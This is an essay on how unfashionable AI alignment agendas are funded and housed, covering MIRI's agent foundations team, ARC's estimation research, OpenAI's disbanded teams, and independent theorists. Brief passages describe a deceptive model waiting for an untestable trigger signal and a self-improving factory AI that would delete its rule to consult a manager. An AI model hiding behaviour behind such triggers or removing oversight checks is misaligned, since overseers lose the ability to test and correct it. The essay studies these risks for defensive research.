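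Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, confirmed the grant just six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution pays well above academic norms. About a year and a half after giving up tenure, Murfet had resources that a mathematics department could hardly have offered him.

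Murfet also gave up his permanent post, while Russell and Bengio kept theirs. If assistance games come to nothing, Russell is still a professor at Berkeley. If LawZero runs out of money, Bengio still has his chair, though the researchers he hired would have to look for work. If Resolution fails, Murfet would have to find a new post, though his reputation would probably help. Resolution began with a single funder. For now, Murfet has a large grant instead of a permanent contract, and how good an exchange that was depends on how long the funder stays interested.

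### The students' share of the risk

A professor's security does not extend to the students and postdocs, who often do much of the work. AssistanceZero has eight authors, and its two professors, Russell and Anca Dragan, are listed last, where senior researchers in the field usually appear.

Under the invented figures from earlier, working on an unfashionable agenda has a career cost of $16,000 for a tenured professor and $208,000 for a newcomer. If a professor and four students all work on one, their combined cost is $848,000, and the students bear 98% of it. The professor may feel that the group is taking a modest risk because the professor's own share is modest.

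How much of the career risk students actually bear depends on what the agenda teaches them. AssistanceZero appeared at one of the main machine learning conferences, and anyone who worked on it learned to train agents and run experiments, skills many employers want. Students of singular learning theory can show experiments on language models as well as theorems, while someone who spent the same years on an abandoned problem in agent foundations might have only theorems. A supervisor can reduce a student's risk considerably by making sure part of the thesis would interest people who think the agenda is wrong.

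Several former students did well. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rohin Shah, who also worked on assistance games as a Berkeley doctoral student, went to DeepMind. Edmund Lau, who studied singular learning theory with Murfet at Melbourne, moved to the UK AI Security Institute. These cases are reassuring, but students who stayed in research are easier to trace than those who left, because they kept publishing.

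Murfet has argued that students and academics in related fields will publish something anyway, so it may as well be alignment work. This is a fair point about machine learning students choosing between two publishable topics, but it is less persuasive for a student choosing between a busy area of machine learning and an agenda with three people on it, because work on the agenda may produce nothing to publish.

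Some people joined without a professor's protection or a student's place. Timaeus's two other full-time founders, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, both had master's degrees in physics. Van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of a trading firm, so he probably had a good fallback, though not in academia.

When a professor leaves a university, the agenda may gain engineers but lose its supply of newcomers. Timaeus had planned to pilot a course at Melbourne on mathematical methods in AI safety, which is much easier with a lecturer on the staff. Resolution, by contrast, does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that it could reduce opportunities for such people by hiring experienced researchers who might otherwise have helped to start other organisations. They suggest that the field create posts like postdocs for young researchers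 with their own agendas, but somebody else would have to supervise them.

### How much academia contributes

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics in neighbouring areas make a contribution of at least the same order of magnitude as that of the researchers who work on AI safety directly. Universities employ so many AI researchers that even a small overlap with alignment adds up. Leech estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

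(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of work that makes AI more capable, CS is the part of that work that also helps with short-term safety, S is the share aimed directly at short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety that carries over to the long-term problem.

For example, take 90,000 academics, near the low end of Leech's range, and some invented percentages: 90% for C, 5% for CS, 2% for S and 10% for SL. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 people. Leech assumed that adjacent work is 80% less effective than work aimed at alignment, which reduces the 585 to the equivalent of 117 people. A 2019 review of the dedicated field covered a similar number of researchers, roughly 110.

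The result depends heavily on the discount. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied that the problem probably needs "really focused attention" and that the discount should be much larger. A 95% discount reduces the 117 people to 29. Leech had low confidence in the numbers. The model is most useful for showing what someone would have to believe to dismiss academia altogether.

Later counts have not settled the matter, because they depend so much on what one includes. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University data project, used a very broad definition and found about 45,000 AI safety articles, still a small fraction of AI research. Growth in that total may not help unfashionable agendas. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that a doctorate becomes more attractive as academic alignment careers become easier, but less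 valuable to the field as academic-style research becomes less neglected.

Watanabe's theory is probably a better argument for academia than any headcount. He and a small group worked on it for two decades, and alignment researchers later found a use for it that he had not intended. That use would have been hard to predict with Leech's model, and nobody can tell in advance which other obscure theory will matter.

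The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that the field should rely more on universities and less on independent researchers, because publishing would force people to state concrete problems and universities would provide mentors. A commenter, Simon, objected that academics have to publish, so they concentrate on current systems and on subproblems "that don't take that long to solve". The author replied that science makes progress through well-defined problems.

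The three agendas give each side some support. For years, assistance-game papers dealt with lemons and gemstones, which look like the small, solvable problems Simon had in mind. But those papers kept work on the idea going until a team could attempt something larger, and Watanabe's 20 years show that publishing does not always drive people away from slow work. Simon's complaint about speed is harder to answer. Nine years from a 2016 paper to a Minecraft assistant is respectable for a university but would be too slow for anyone who expects very powerful AI within five years.

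Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also replied to the post, thought the choice should depend on the project and the person. Some projects suit a university and others are a terrible fit, and someone who already has a faculty post is in a very different position from someone without the credentials to get one. Still, he expected that a given person would usually be more productive as the technical co-founder of a nonprofit than as a professor. Murfet's career fits that view so far, though Melbourne paid for the years he spent working out what the nonprofit would do.

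Byrnes also distinguished between funding a particular professor's project, which a funder can judge on its merits, and endowing a chair in AI safety. He suspected that a university would take the money for a chair, carry on with whatever its professors were already doing, and add the words "AGI safety" to the press release.

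## An institute that closed its research team: MIRI and agent foundations

A nonprofit can hire several people to work full-time on a subject with few journals, students or jobs, which a university department would rarely do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employed an agent foundations team for about a decade and parted ways with it in June 2024. The team's members had to keep the confidence of MIRI's leaders rather than impress a hiring committee. Those leaders were chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president.

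### Logical induction

The 10^100th digit of π is fixed, but nobody knows what it is, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, including that digit. No real machine can meet that standard. This matters for alignment because what a program will do is also a mathematical fact, and a system deciding whether to trust another program has to judge it without working out everything it will ever do.

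In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an answer called logical induction, which treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the system assigns to the statement. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, while many trading programs search for mispriced shares.

Let W(n, v) be the value of a trader's holdings on day n if v is the correct list of which statements are true and which are false. We count only lists that are consistent with everything proved by day n. A trader exploits the market if W has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that the trader risks a limited sum for unlimited gains. A logical inductor is a market that no reasonably fast trading program can exploit.

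For example, suppose shares that pay $1 if a particular distant digit of π is 7 keep selling for 50 cents. A trader who sells one share a day, each on a different digit, has to pay out about one time in ten, so it makes an average profit of 40 cents per share. If it limits its open bets, it could keep doing this indefinitely. In a market that nobody can exploit, the price must therefore fall to about 10 cents before anyone has calculated the digits.

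Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program could run such a market. Their algorithm gives each trading program a limited budget, adds up all the orders, and finds prices at which the traders together could make almost no profit. They also showed that the prices settle over time and that the system learns, roughly speaking, to trust its own future beliefs. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The theory also covers only what a system should believe, not what it should do.

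### Embedded agency

In most theories of rational choice, the agent is like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and cannot be altered by anything in it. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, is smaller than that world, and can change itself or build a successor. Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski described the resulting problems in 2018 under the name embedded agency.

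One of their examples is a program that must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. The program can read its own code and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would earn. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the program is going to take the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it earns nothing" is true simply because it won't take the $10. The program may find a proof of that statement first, take the $5 because of it, and so make the statement true. This happens with some natural ways of searching for proofs. Nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what "if I took the $10" should mean to a program that can reason about its own code.

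Demski and Garrabrant sorted the difficulties into four groups. An agent has to reason about choices it will not make, model a world larger than itself, trust a successor that may be smarter than it is, and keep its own parts from working against it. Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes his main interest as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. Embedded agency was mostly a set of open problems, and logical induction solved only part of one of them.

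The work was slow largely because the right definition was hard to find. A mathematician with an agreed definition can at least tell whether a theorem is true. The team could spend a year on a definition, discover that it allowed something absurd, and have little to publish. Earlier attempts at reasoning about unproved mathematics had only some of the properties researchers wanted, and nobody could tell how close they were to the right definition.

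It is also hard to say which department would have hired for this work. Philosophers study rational choice and logicians study proof, so individual academics might well have been interested. But a machine learning department would probably have wanted experiments, and a mathematics department would have had applicants who had proved more theorems on established problems. At MIRI these people could work together on a salary. MIRI paid 15 people more than $100,000 each in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025).

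### How MIRI moved from research to policy

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, recounted the institute's history in its strategy update at the start of 2024. Its founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of AI because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became the focus in 2013.

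In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a separate set of alignment projects that relied much more on engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was not judging agent foundations. That team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

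In 2023, politicians and the public took warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. New language models also made some of the leaders think there was less time left. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI prioritised an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and public communication to support it. Research became a lower priority, although Bourgon promised to continue it.

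The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in the time available. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and did not call the agenda a failure. Its senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with its own restricted funds, as the forecasting project AI Impacts already had. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations for a project and handles its administration. The leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense.

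Leaders who expected advanced AI within nine years had some reason to close the team. The logical induction paper, one of the team's best results, came three years after MIRI turned to agent foundations and was still a long way from anything an engineer could use. But given the same record, someone who expected advanced AI to take thirty years might have hired more people.

### Whether money was the constraint

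MIRI had been relying on earlier gifts, the largest of which was $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The table combines figures from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

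| Year | Research | Outreach | All spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.1 million | $0.9 million | $7.1 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $3.2 million | $1.8 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |
| 2025 | $1.8 million | $3.8 million | $7.7 million | $12.4 million |

MIRI's research spending fell by about two-thirds in two years, while its outreach spending quadrupled. Spending on alignment research probably fell even more steeply, because MIRI's 2024 tax return describes its research as technical work to support AI governance.

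MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. If the team had five members who each cost $250,000 a year with overheads, three more years would have cost $3.75 million, or 19% of what MIRI had at the end of 2023. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and said it was not in urgent need of funds.

MIRI's money was limited, however. Donations and grants brought in only about $600,000 in 2024, and MIRI did not know whether the people who had paid for mathematics would also pay for a policy campaign. Keeping the team for three more years would have cost about as much as seven months of MIRI's total spending at the 2024 rate. MIRI's finances later improved a great deal. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million and that two donors then gave another $12.9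 million, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. But MIRI could not have counted on any of this in 2024, and the donors were supporting its new strategy. The decision to close the team seems to have been mainly about what MIRI's leaders thought the money could achieve.

### Should an organisation that wants a pause pay for the research?

Critics of the closure thought it fit poorly with MIRI's new strategy. The point of a pause in AI development would presumably be to make time for alignment research. If MIRI stopped the race for twenty years, there would be plenty of time for slow theoretical work, and the main reason for closing the team would disappear.

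A small calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance of a long pause and r the chance that alignment research succeeds given one. If success requires both, its probability is p × r. Suppose p is 5% and r is 20%, which gives 1%. If another million dollars of campaigning raised p to 6%, the probability would rise to 1.2%. The same million spent on research would have to raise r to 24% to do as well. So whether someone who wants a pause should also fund research depends on how much the research would raise r.

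Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have thought that it would raise r very little. According to MIRI, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to those smarter people. This position is consistent, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Smarter people would still need somewhere to start, and they would probably do better with a group of active experts than with only old papers. It is also much harder to rebuild a dispersed team than to keep one together.

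Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, disagreed with the new priorities for another reason. She thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. Few of the many organisations that can campaign had people who had spent ten years on these problems.

The best reply to the critics is that an institute has to be able to drop work its leaders no longer believe in. Bourgon wrote that MIRI should abandon old beliefs or strategies that proved mistaken. Leaders who expect nothing from a project are unlikely to recruit well for it, argue for it with donors or notice when it is going wrong. Kitcher's argument that holdouts are good for a whole field also doesn't imply that any one organisation must employ them.

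This is a good reason not to run the team in-house, but a weaker one for turning down fiscal sponsorship, since MIRI's leaders would only have had to tolerate the work while other people paid for it. There may have been good practical objections. Sponsorship takes administrative time, and some donors who would pay for mathematics might not want any connection with a campaign to halt AI. The researchers may also have preferred to raise money and set their own direction elsewhere. MIRI did not say in its announcement which of these mattered.

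### The costs to the team

The researchers had less time for research even before their jobs ended. Demski wrote that the decision process, and then grant applications and job hunting, took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. A little over a month after leaving, he still had no funding and was asking readers to support him directly.

MIRI's secrecy probably made this harder. In 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping new research private by default, for fear that some results would help people build dangerous systems sooner. Demski accepts that some work should be secret, mostly work that could make AI dangerously capable. But he thought private research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also came away "somewhat burned-out" about highly secretive work. The idea had always been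 that a good enough result from the team would lead to something, but it was never clear to him what.

Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to find work elsewhere, because other employers cannot judge work they are not allowed to read. This hardly mattered while MIRI was paying the salaries, because the people judging the work could see it, but it began to matter when those people changed their minds about the work.

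### Rules that would have protected the work

MIRI's staff depended on the beliefs of a few people rather than on a job market. This served them well for a decade, and few universities would have offered them anything like it. But those beliefs could change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the team's work, and when they did, every member was affected at once. Appealing to the board would not have helped much, since Yudkowsky chaired it. MIRI's stated purpose did not protect the team either. Its 2025 accounts still describe it as pursuing its aim through "study of the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", even though it has closed its research team.

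Money reserved for agent foundations would have made the most difference. At the end of 2023, MIRI held $9 million in restricted funds. Nearly all of it was restricted only by date, and most of the rest was for AI Impacts. The anonymous investor's terms had given MIRI years of funding but hadn't reserved any of it for a particular agenda. If the investor had reserved the final $5.6 million for agent foundations, it would have paid for the hypothetical five-person team for about four and a half years.

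A restriction of this kind must also say where the money goes if the institute loses interest, because its leaders still control hiring and can leave the fund unspent. The donor could require MIRI to pass whatever remains to another charity that will employ the same people. A later grant came fairly close to this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half through MIRI and half through another charity, Ashgro. At the end of 2025, MIRI held $192,911 in a restricted fund for the programme. So MIRI was able to hold money for a named research programme, whatever had ruled out that arrangement for the team in 2024.

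A notice period would have helped the agenda less but the researchers more. Demski had months of warning, in a sense, but he spent much of that time taking part in the decision. Notice is most useful when it starts after the decision is final. A year's paid notice from that point would have cost $1.25 million for five people, about a fifth of MIRI's 2024 spending, and would have let them finish papers and apply for grants while still employed.

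These protections would also make it harder to stop work that should stop. If a donor had locked money into the 2017 engineering push, MIRI might have had to keep funding an approach its own leaders had given up on. A fixed term of perhaps five years, with a review by outside mathematicians before any renewal, would limit the waste. But the reviewers would have to see the research, so the institute could not keep all of it secret.

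## An institute led by a senior researcher: the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. He had no tenured post, but he had a reputation from leading alignment research at OpenAI and helping to develop RLHF, the training method based on human ratings. ARC is a nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for alignment methods that would keep working however capable AI systems become. Arb Research calls ARC's agenda "heuristic explanations" and lists it among the smallest in its count.

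ARC has stayed small. It had two research staff when it advertised for more in its early 2022 hiring round, and its staff page now lists five full-time researchers. It also once housed a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That team became a separate organisation, METR.

In April 2024 the US government made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, which was housed at NIST, the federal standards agency (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Jacob Hilton led ARC while he was away. By August 2026 Christiano was back as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

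### Why Christiano went back

Christiano explains his reasons in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In his view, nearly all current research tries to influence what models learn from training, stop badly behaved models from doing harm, or detect bad behaviour. He thinks methods of the same type are likely to fail together. For example, if every sufficiently capable model ends up doing whatever training rewards, no adjustment to the details of training will help.

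This strengthens Kitcher's argument for dividing a field's labour. If the main approaches share a weakness, adding even a hundred researchers to them may help little in cases where that weakness matters.

Christiano planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Few people who run theoretical institutes make forecasts this specific, and funders can check in 2027 how this one turned out.

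### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million runs. The chance that 1,000 random tests all look fine is

0.999999^1000 ≈ 99.9%

Testers would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If people then used the model a billion times a day, it would fail about a thousand times a day.

A one-in-a-million chance is far too high for a failure that could end human control of AI. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of visiting ARC in December 2025, describes how one might establish a chance as low as 10^−30, which no amount of testing could do. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10^−10, its probability is below 10^−30. Engineers reason in a similar way about accidents at nuclear power plants.

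The main difficulty is that the three conditions may not be independent. If a model deliberately brought them about together, the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 10^−10, a hundred billion billion times higher than if they were independent. So ARC has to break a model into simple parts and show both that each part is usually harmless and that the parts cannot work together to cause harm.

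### Estimating behaviour without samples

ARC tries to calculate what a network will do from the network's structure. It calls an estimate mechanistic if it is made without assuming that the network will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones.

A single artificial neuron illustrates the difference. Many neurons pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose the input to one of them follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Estimating its average output from 100 random inputs will typically give an error of about 0.06. Cutting the error to 0.006 takes 10,000 inputs, because ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many samples. But someone who knows the shape of the curve can calculate the average directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

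In a network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates a summary of the first layer's outputs. The summary contains their averages, how much they vary, and numbers describing how they depart from a bell curve. The method then uses that summary to calculate one for the second layer, and so on through the last layer. A longer summary takes more computation but usually gives a more accurate answer.

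ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a physicist on ARC's staff, gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who checks 1,000 of these numbers might find 520 that score +1 and 480 that score −1, for a total of +40.

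- Sampling estimate: 40 / 1,000 = 0.04
- Mechanistic estimate: 40 / 2^30 ≈ 0.00000004

Sampling relies on the first thousand numbers being representative of the other billion. The mechanistic estimate starts from the expectation that evens and odds balance, and adjusts the total only for numbers somebody has checked. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate here. It would do badly if the scores had a pattern that nobody had noticed. In that case, ARC would look for an explanation of the pattern and add it to the calculation.

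### From random networks to trained ones

Trained networks are full of such patterns because training builds them in. ARC assumes there is a structural reason whenever a network behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely by chance, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. It hopes to detect each piece of structure as training adds it and supply it to the estimator as "advice". Looking only at the finished network might not be enough, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would.

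A developer with a good enough estimator could calculate the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to reduce that number. Nobody would have to wait for a catastrophic example to turn up. Winer divides the plan into five parts, one of them optional, and is frank about how far along each one is:

| Part of the plan | State of the work in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's weights | Often beat sampling on random networks |
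| Finding structure during training and turning it into advice | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| Handling real-world data | Little concrete work, but now a set of bounded technical questions |
| A mathematical definition of good behaviour | The most neglected part |
| Detecting good results reached for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture |

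Most of the progress is in the top row. ARC spent several years on a general theory of informal mathematical arguments before settling on the narrower goal of beating sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the progress that followed as the fastest its author had seen since first interning there in 2022. The main result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. For wide MLPs, ARC's method reaches a given accuracy with substantially less computation than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

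These networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing and have no goals to hide. The result is therefore a long way from detecting deception. Christiano acknowledges that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. ARC's practice set, AlgZoo, contains tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One has 432 parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large.

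In earlier experiments on trained language models, Hilton and Gabriel Wu compared ways of estimating how often a small model would produce a very rare output, and the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes how ARC then did more theoretical work on the same question. That was a reasonable response to a poor first result, but ARC will have to return to trained models for its theory to matter.

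Christiano divides the agenda into two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand, so he hopes that computers can learn explanations for what other computers have learned. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

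### An unconvinced insider

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for fifteen months, until January 2025, and then published three posts on the obstacles to its agenda. His main worry was about facts that a model has picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. ARC therefore has to accept some regularities as brute facts. But it then needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as another brute fact, which would defeat the purpose of the research.

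Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, that the plan had become much clearer. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a closed computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. In the case of a chess program, the system consists only of the rules of the game and the network, so an estimator should predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games out. This aim is better than the old one because failure on chess would be unambiguous. It is also more ambitious than the agenda Matolcsi already thought was too hard.

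The distinction between the model and its data is also weaker when the data comes from other models. Winer argues that we can safely learn about real-world data by sampling, since nobody has optimised nature to fool us, whereas training may have optimised a model to do so. But much of what a model now reads was written by other models, because users paste in AI-written text and agents send each other messages. The same pressures that made the model suspect may well have shaped this data, and filtering it out will get harder as it becomes more common.

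A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that no tester can produce, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. The chance of that signal appearing in random data is practically zero, so even a perfect estimate would make the model look safe, although someone might send it the signal later.

ARC's mathematics looks solid, but its case for safety depends mostly on parts of the plan that don't exist yet. According to ARC's paper on random networks, the existing method could also make some kinds of training much more efficient, which would help a company build more capable models as well as safer ones.

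In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi writes that he was sceptical from the start but hoped either to be persuaded or to persuade the others to stop. After six months the arguments were repeating themselves, and after eight he was changing the subject when friends asked about his research. He stayed for another seven months because he thought of himself as a mathematician who couldn't code and feared he would find no other job in AI safety.

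That fear was unfounded. He spent his afternoons reading about other areas of the field, then got offers from the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. He took the European job and later said he enjoyed it more than any of his research posts. In the earlier formula, he had greatly overestimated the loss if things went badly. One case can't show how common this is, and he is probably easier to employ than most. Still, it suggests that an institute could easily lower the career risk of its agenda by giving junior staff time to learn about the rest of the field, so that they know what else they could do.

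His account also shows how hard it can be to criticise an agenda led by more senior researchers. Matolcsi says he spent most of his time at ARC putting variations of three basic questions to Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people who thought most about the overall plan. Their answers sounded convincing, but he could never reconstruct them afterwards, and he couldn't tell whether he was missing something or they were deluding themselves. A former colleague replied that his objections concerned finer details, not the basics. To its credit, ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plan.

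### What seniority provided

Christiano's reputation helped ARC offer good salaries almost immediately. In early 2022, when it was less than a year old and had two researchers, it advertised posts at $150,000 to $400,000 a year. Even the bottom of that range was more than Timaeus was advertising three years later. ARC's early public grants were modest. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* gives a total of just over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, as of July 2022. That was less than a year's salary at the middle of the range, so ARC presumably had other money as well.

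It could also recruit people who had never worked on alignment. Winer was a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he invited the physicist who visited in December 2025, after they met at a workshop. The visitor found that ARC ran much like a university computer science laboratory, with regular meetings, papers and whiteboard arguments about combinatorics problems. Candidates usually come for ten weeks before either side commits to a permanent job. This lowers the career risk considerably, since a mathematician can try the agenda for a summer and leave with a problem that other mathematicians would recognise.

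Winer thinks ARC can hand some of its problems to academics who already know a particular type of function well. The estimators are especially suitable, since one person can work on transformers while another works on something from physics. ARC has also opened the work to anyone through a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve ARC's estimates for random networks. Entrants don't need a job at ARC, and a good score is evidence of skill even to an employer who thinks the agenda is hopeless. But the contest covers only the best-developed part of the plan. A contest on finding structure in trained networks isn't possible yet, because nobody can say precisely what a correct entry would be.

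Seniority also let Christiano move into government and return with his standing intact. At first after his return, he spent a day a week advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI Safety Institute's successor. A junior theorist who left for two years might have struggled to return to any research post, let alone the top one.

ARC kept going without him, which is a good sign for any agenda that depends on a well-known founder. It turned towards beating sampling in 2025, while he was in government. He was probably still involved to some extent, since ARC credits him with a share of some work it published before its June 2026 update. But other people were clearly able to run the agenda and improve it.

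The drawback is that a person with so many options keeps getting new ones. In September 2026, within weeks of announcing his return, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board* says that he will sit on its Safety and Security Committee, and that in his work as a government adviser he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Someone who believes that has good reason to help oversee a leading AI company, but doing so leaves him less time for ARC.

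The problem of comparative advantage applies here too. Christiano takes almost no career risk, because he could find another good post within weeks if ARC failed. But the field loses a lot when he works on an approach with a 10% chance of success, since few other people could do his work in government or on OpenAI's board. A senior researcher may therefore contribute most by starting an agenda, recruiting for it and lending it credibility, while people with fewer other commitments do most of the research. ARC worked roughly this way from 2024 to 2026.

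### Senior researchers inside AI companies

A senior researcher who wants money and computing power could instead stay at an AI company. The pay is excellent, but the researcher does not control whether the work continues.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ten months later, in May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike said that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

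In September 2024 OpenAI set up a smaller team for "mission alignment", led by Joshua Achiam, to help staff and the public understand the company's purpose. By February 2026 it had disbanded that team too. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and the other members took different roles.

Neither team was working on an unfashionable agenda. Superalignment was one of the best-known projects in the field, and mission alignment was hardly a research programme. This makes their closures more worrying as precedents, because a company that will close a famous team can close an obscure one without outsiders noticing.

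Seniority at a company protects a researcher's career much better than their research. Leike was leading alignment research at Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever founded a new company. MIRI's leaders also kept their posts when they closed the agent foundations team, but they at least had believed in its work.

ARC's governance gives its founder more control. Christiano is executive director and one of only three board members, so nobody can easily move his researchers to product work, but few people can tell him to stop either. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales less well than training itself. That test is clear enough, but he will have a large say in whether a method fails it.

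## Independent theorists on grants: Demski, Kosoy and Wentworth

Independent theorists have no employer that can close their agenda or reassign them to other work, but they have to raise their own money, often a year at a time. Abram Demski became independent after MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. John Wentworth left a job as a data scientist to do independent research. Vanessa Kosoy has built a very small organisation around her agenda and also has a university affiliation.

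### Demski: keeping a property through self-modification

Demski works on the tiling problem, which is to determine when an agent that can modify itself or design its successor will keep a given property. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have those properties will never choose a modification that changes them.

For example, suppose an AI system runs a factory, its only goal is to maximize output, and it has to ask a manager before any major change. Asking reduces output by 1 unit. If the manager catches a mistake that would lose 20 units one time in ten, asking saves 2 units on average, so the system has a reason to keep the rule. If the system improves until it makes that mistake only one time in fifty, asking saves only 0.4 units on average, and the system would delete the rule if it could. Its developers would then have to prevent that, which Demski describes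 as being in a fight with one's own system.

The hardest part is for an agent to trust a successor it can't predict. People can trust a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make, because they know its goal. An agent needs similar general reasons to trust a successor more capable than itself. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever policy would have looked best in advance, gives a simple tiling result, but that result is useful only if we already know what the agent would do in every situation. Logical induction suits agents that can't foresee their own conclusions, but has so far yielded only a limited tiling result.

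A tiling theorem could also apply between people and machines. If humans are the predecessor and an AI system is the successor, the theorem would identify when people can justifiably trust the system. If the roles are reversed, it would identify when the system would leave human decisions alone.

In December 2024, Demski drafted a funding request for Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling, apart from some students he was about to take on. He gave himself a 75% chance of spending at least 60% of the following year on the problem, or about three days a week.

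### Paying for one researcher

Demski asked for $144,000 for the year:

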